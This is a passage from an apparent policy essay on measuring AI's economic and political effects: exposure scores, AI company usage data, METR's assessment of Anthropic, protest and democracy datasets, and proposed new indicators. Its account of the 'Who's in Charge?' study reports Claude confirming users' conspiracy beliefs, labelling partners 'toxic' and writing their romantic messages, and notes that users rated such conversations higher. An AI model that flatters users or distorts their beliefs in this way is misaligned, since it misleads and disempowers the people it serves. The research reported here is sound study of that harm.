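| Tasks a language model could do or speed up | 0.9 | AI could at least halve the time for about 90% of tasks |
| Actual conversations with Claude | 0.061 | 6.1% of conversations involve programmers' tasks |

The first three of these scores estimate what AI could do, and the last counts what people ask Claude about, so none of them shows that a programmer has lost work. The scores can also conflict. Brookings notes that several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on actual use. Equitable Growth cites research finding that no single score predicts job losses accurately, though several together may do better. A study that finds "exposed" workers falling behind should therefore show that the result holds with more than one score.

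### What AI companies choose to publish

AI companies have the most detailed data on how people use AI. Anthropic's Economic Index, published every few months, sorts conversations with Claude by the kind of work they involve. In September 2025, it found that 77% of business use through the API, which lets companies build Claude into their own software, was handing tasks over to the model, compared with about half of use in the chat product. Anthropic (2026) has since added monthly figures and a survey of users about how AI is changing their work.

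OpenAI's best study, *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), covers companies that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise. The amount of text ChatGPT Enterprise generated for them grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among companies that had already adopted it by June 2025, the amount grew about fourfold. A yes-or-no survey can't detect this growth among existing adopters, because a business that used AI for one email and one that used it all day both answer yes.

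The study by Chatterji and colleagues leaves out use of OpenAI's models through the API. It would not count an insurance company's software that settled claims using an OpenAI model, with no employee typing into a chat window. One of the largest studies of AI at work therefore omits the use that matters most for displacement.

Both companies also decide what to count and when to publish. OpenAI employees and paid contractors wrote the company's study, and they analyzed only a random sample of its publicly traded customers to limit the release of commercially sensitive information. That is a normal business reason, but nobody outside the company can repeat the work. Equitable Growth also points out that data on one company's users can't show what is happening to an occupation as a whole.

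Outsiders know even less about how AI companies use their own models. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which drew on internal data that Anthropic shared, was an unusually serious attempt to find out. METR estimated how much progress had sped up and said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so giving an outsider access clearly helped.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could have helped other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the public still has to take METR's word for the most important part of the assessment. METR could also only do the work because Anthropic agreed to it.

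### Politics and protest

V-Dem publishes its democracy ratings once a year, and in 2026 it classed 44 countries as becoming less democratic. Its experts judge whether elections are fair and whether courts and legislatures can restrain a government, but not whether the government still needs its citizens' work or taxes. If AI replaced most of a country's workers while elections stayed fair, the country's score might not change for years.

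The Crowd Counting Consortium records American protests throughout the year, including where each took place, how many people came, what they wanted and how police responded. It recently found a surge in protests early in Trump's second term. It doesn't record whether protesters won any concessions, so by itself it is a poor guide to leverage. Chenoweth's data on campaigns do record success, but only for movements with very large aims. Data Center Watch is unusual in following ordinary local disputes to their outcome.

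### A study of disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) is the closest attempt to measure disempowerment directly. It analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, using a tool designed to protect users' privacy. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers call a person disempowered in a situation if that person has false beliefs about it, makes value judgments that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. A transcript rarely shows what someone believed or did afterward, so the researchers mostly rated each conversation's potential to cause one of these problems. For example, they looked for conversations in which Claude confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy, called someone's partner "toxic", or wrote complete romantic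 messages for the user to send.

Severe problems were rare. The most common, a potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The problems were concentrated in conversations about personal matters such as relationships and health. Even at these low rates, a hypothetical service with ten million conversations a day could have thousands of severe cases daily.

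Two other results are more worrying. In conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Users also rated these conversations higher than average, so training models on approval alone might make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues are cautious about the trend because different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more.

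The study covers one company's product and mostly measures potential harm. It also provides little evidence about citizen leverage, because someone can be empowered in the study's sense and still have no power over anyone. Sharma and colleagues explicitly allow that a prisoner could be empowered within his situation. An accountant who understands that her employer no longer needs her would not count as disempowered, but a dockworker who believed a chatbot's false story would, even though he could still help shut down a port.

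Their work comes closest to politics in a hypothetical example. Someone who wants to protect a forest asks AI to write a comment to the local government, and the comment doesn't say what she thinks. If this happened often, officials would get a false picture of what citizens wanted. Researchers could check how often it happens by asking people who have used AI to write to officials whether the letters expressed their views.

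### Three measures worth adding

Tax authorities already know how much revenue comes from their largest taxpayers. Ireland publishes the share of corporation tax paid by its ten largest payers, and South Korea and California could do the same for all tax revenue. They could also publish how much income tax comes from people with ordinary earnings. Until they do, researchers can estimate the largest companies' share from their published accounts, although those often don't show when or where a company paid tax.

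**How long companies keep models to themselves.** When a company releases a model, it could state when its staff first used it for ordinary work. The company's access logs contain the date, and an evaluator such as METR could check it. Publishing the date after the release would tell competitors very little. These dates would miss models that a company never releases, so the evaluator should also report each year what share of the company's computing power went to models that only its staff could use.

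To track how many enforcers a government needs, researchers could calculate how many staff police departments used per thousand protesters. The Crowd Counting Consortium already estimates the size of American protests, and researchers could use public records requests to get police payroll, overtime and drone flight records for the same days. Federal agencies such as ICE would be harder to study because they can withhold records of their operations. Congress could ask its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, to study them and the armed forces. The office has already studied how many people the Air Force needs to fly its drones.
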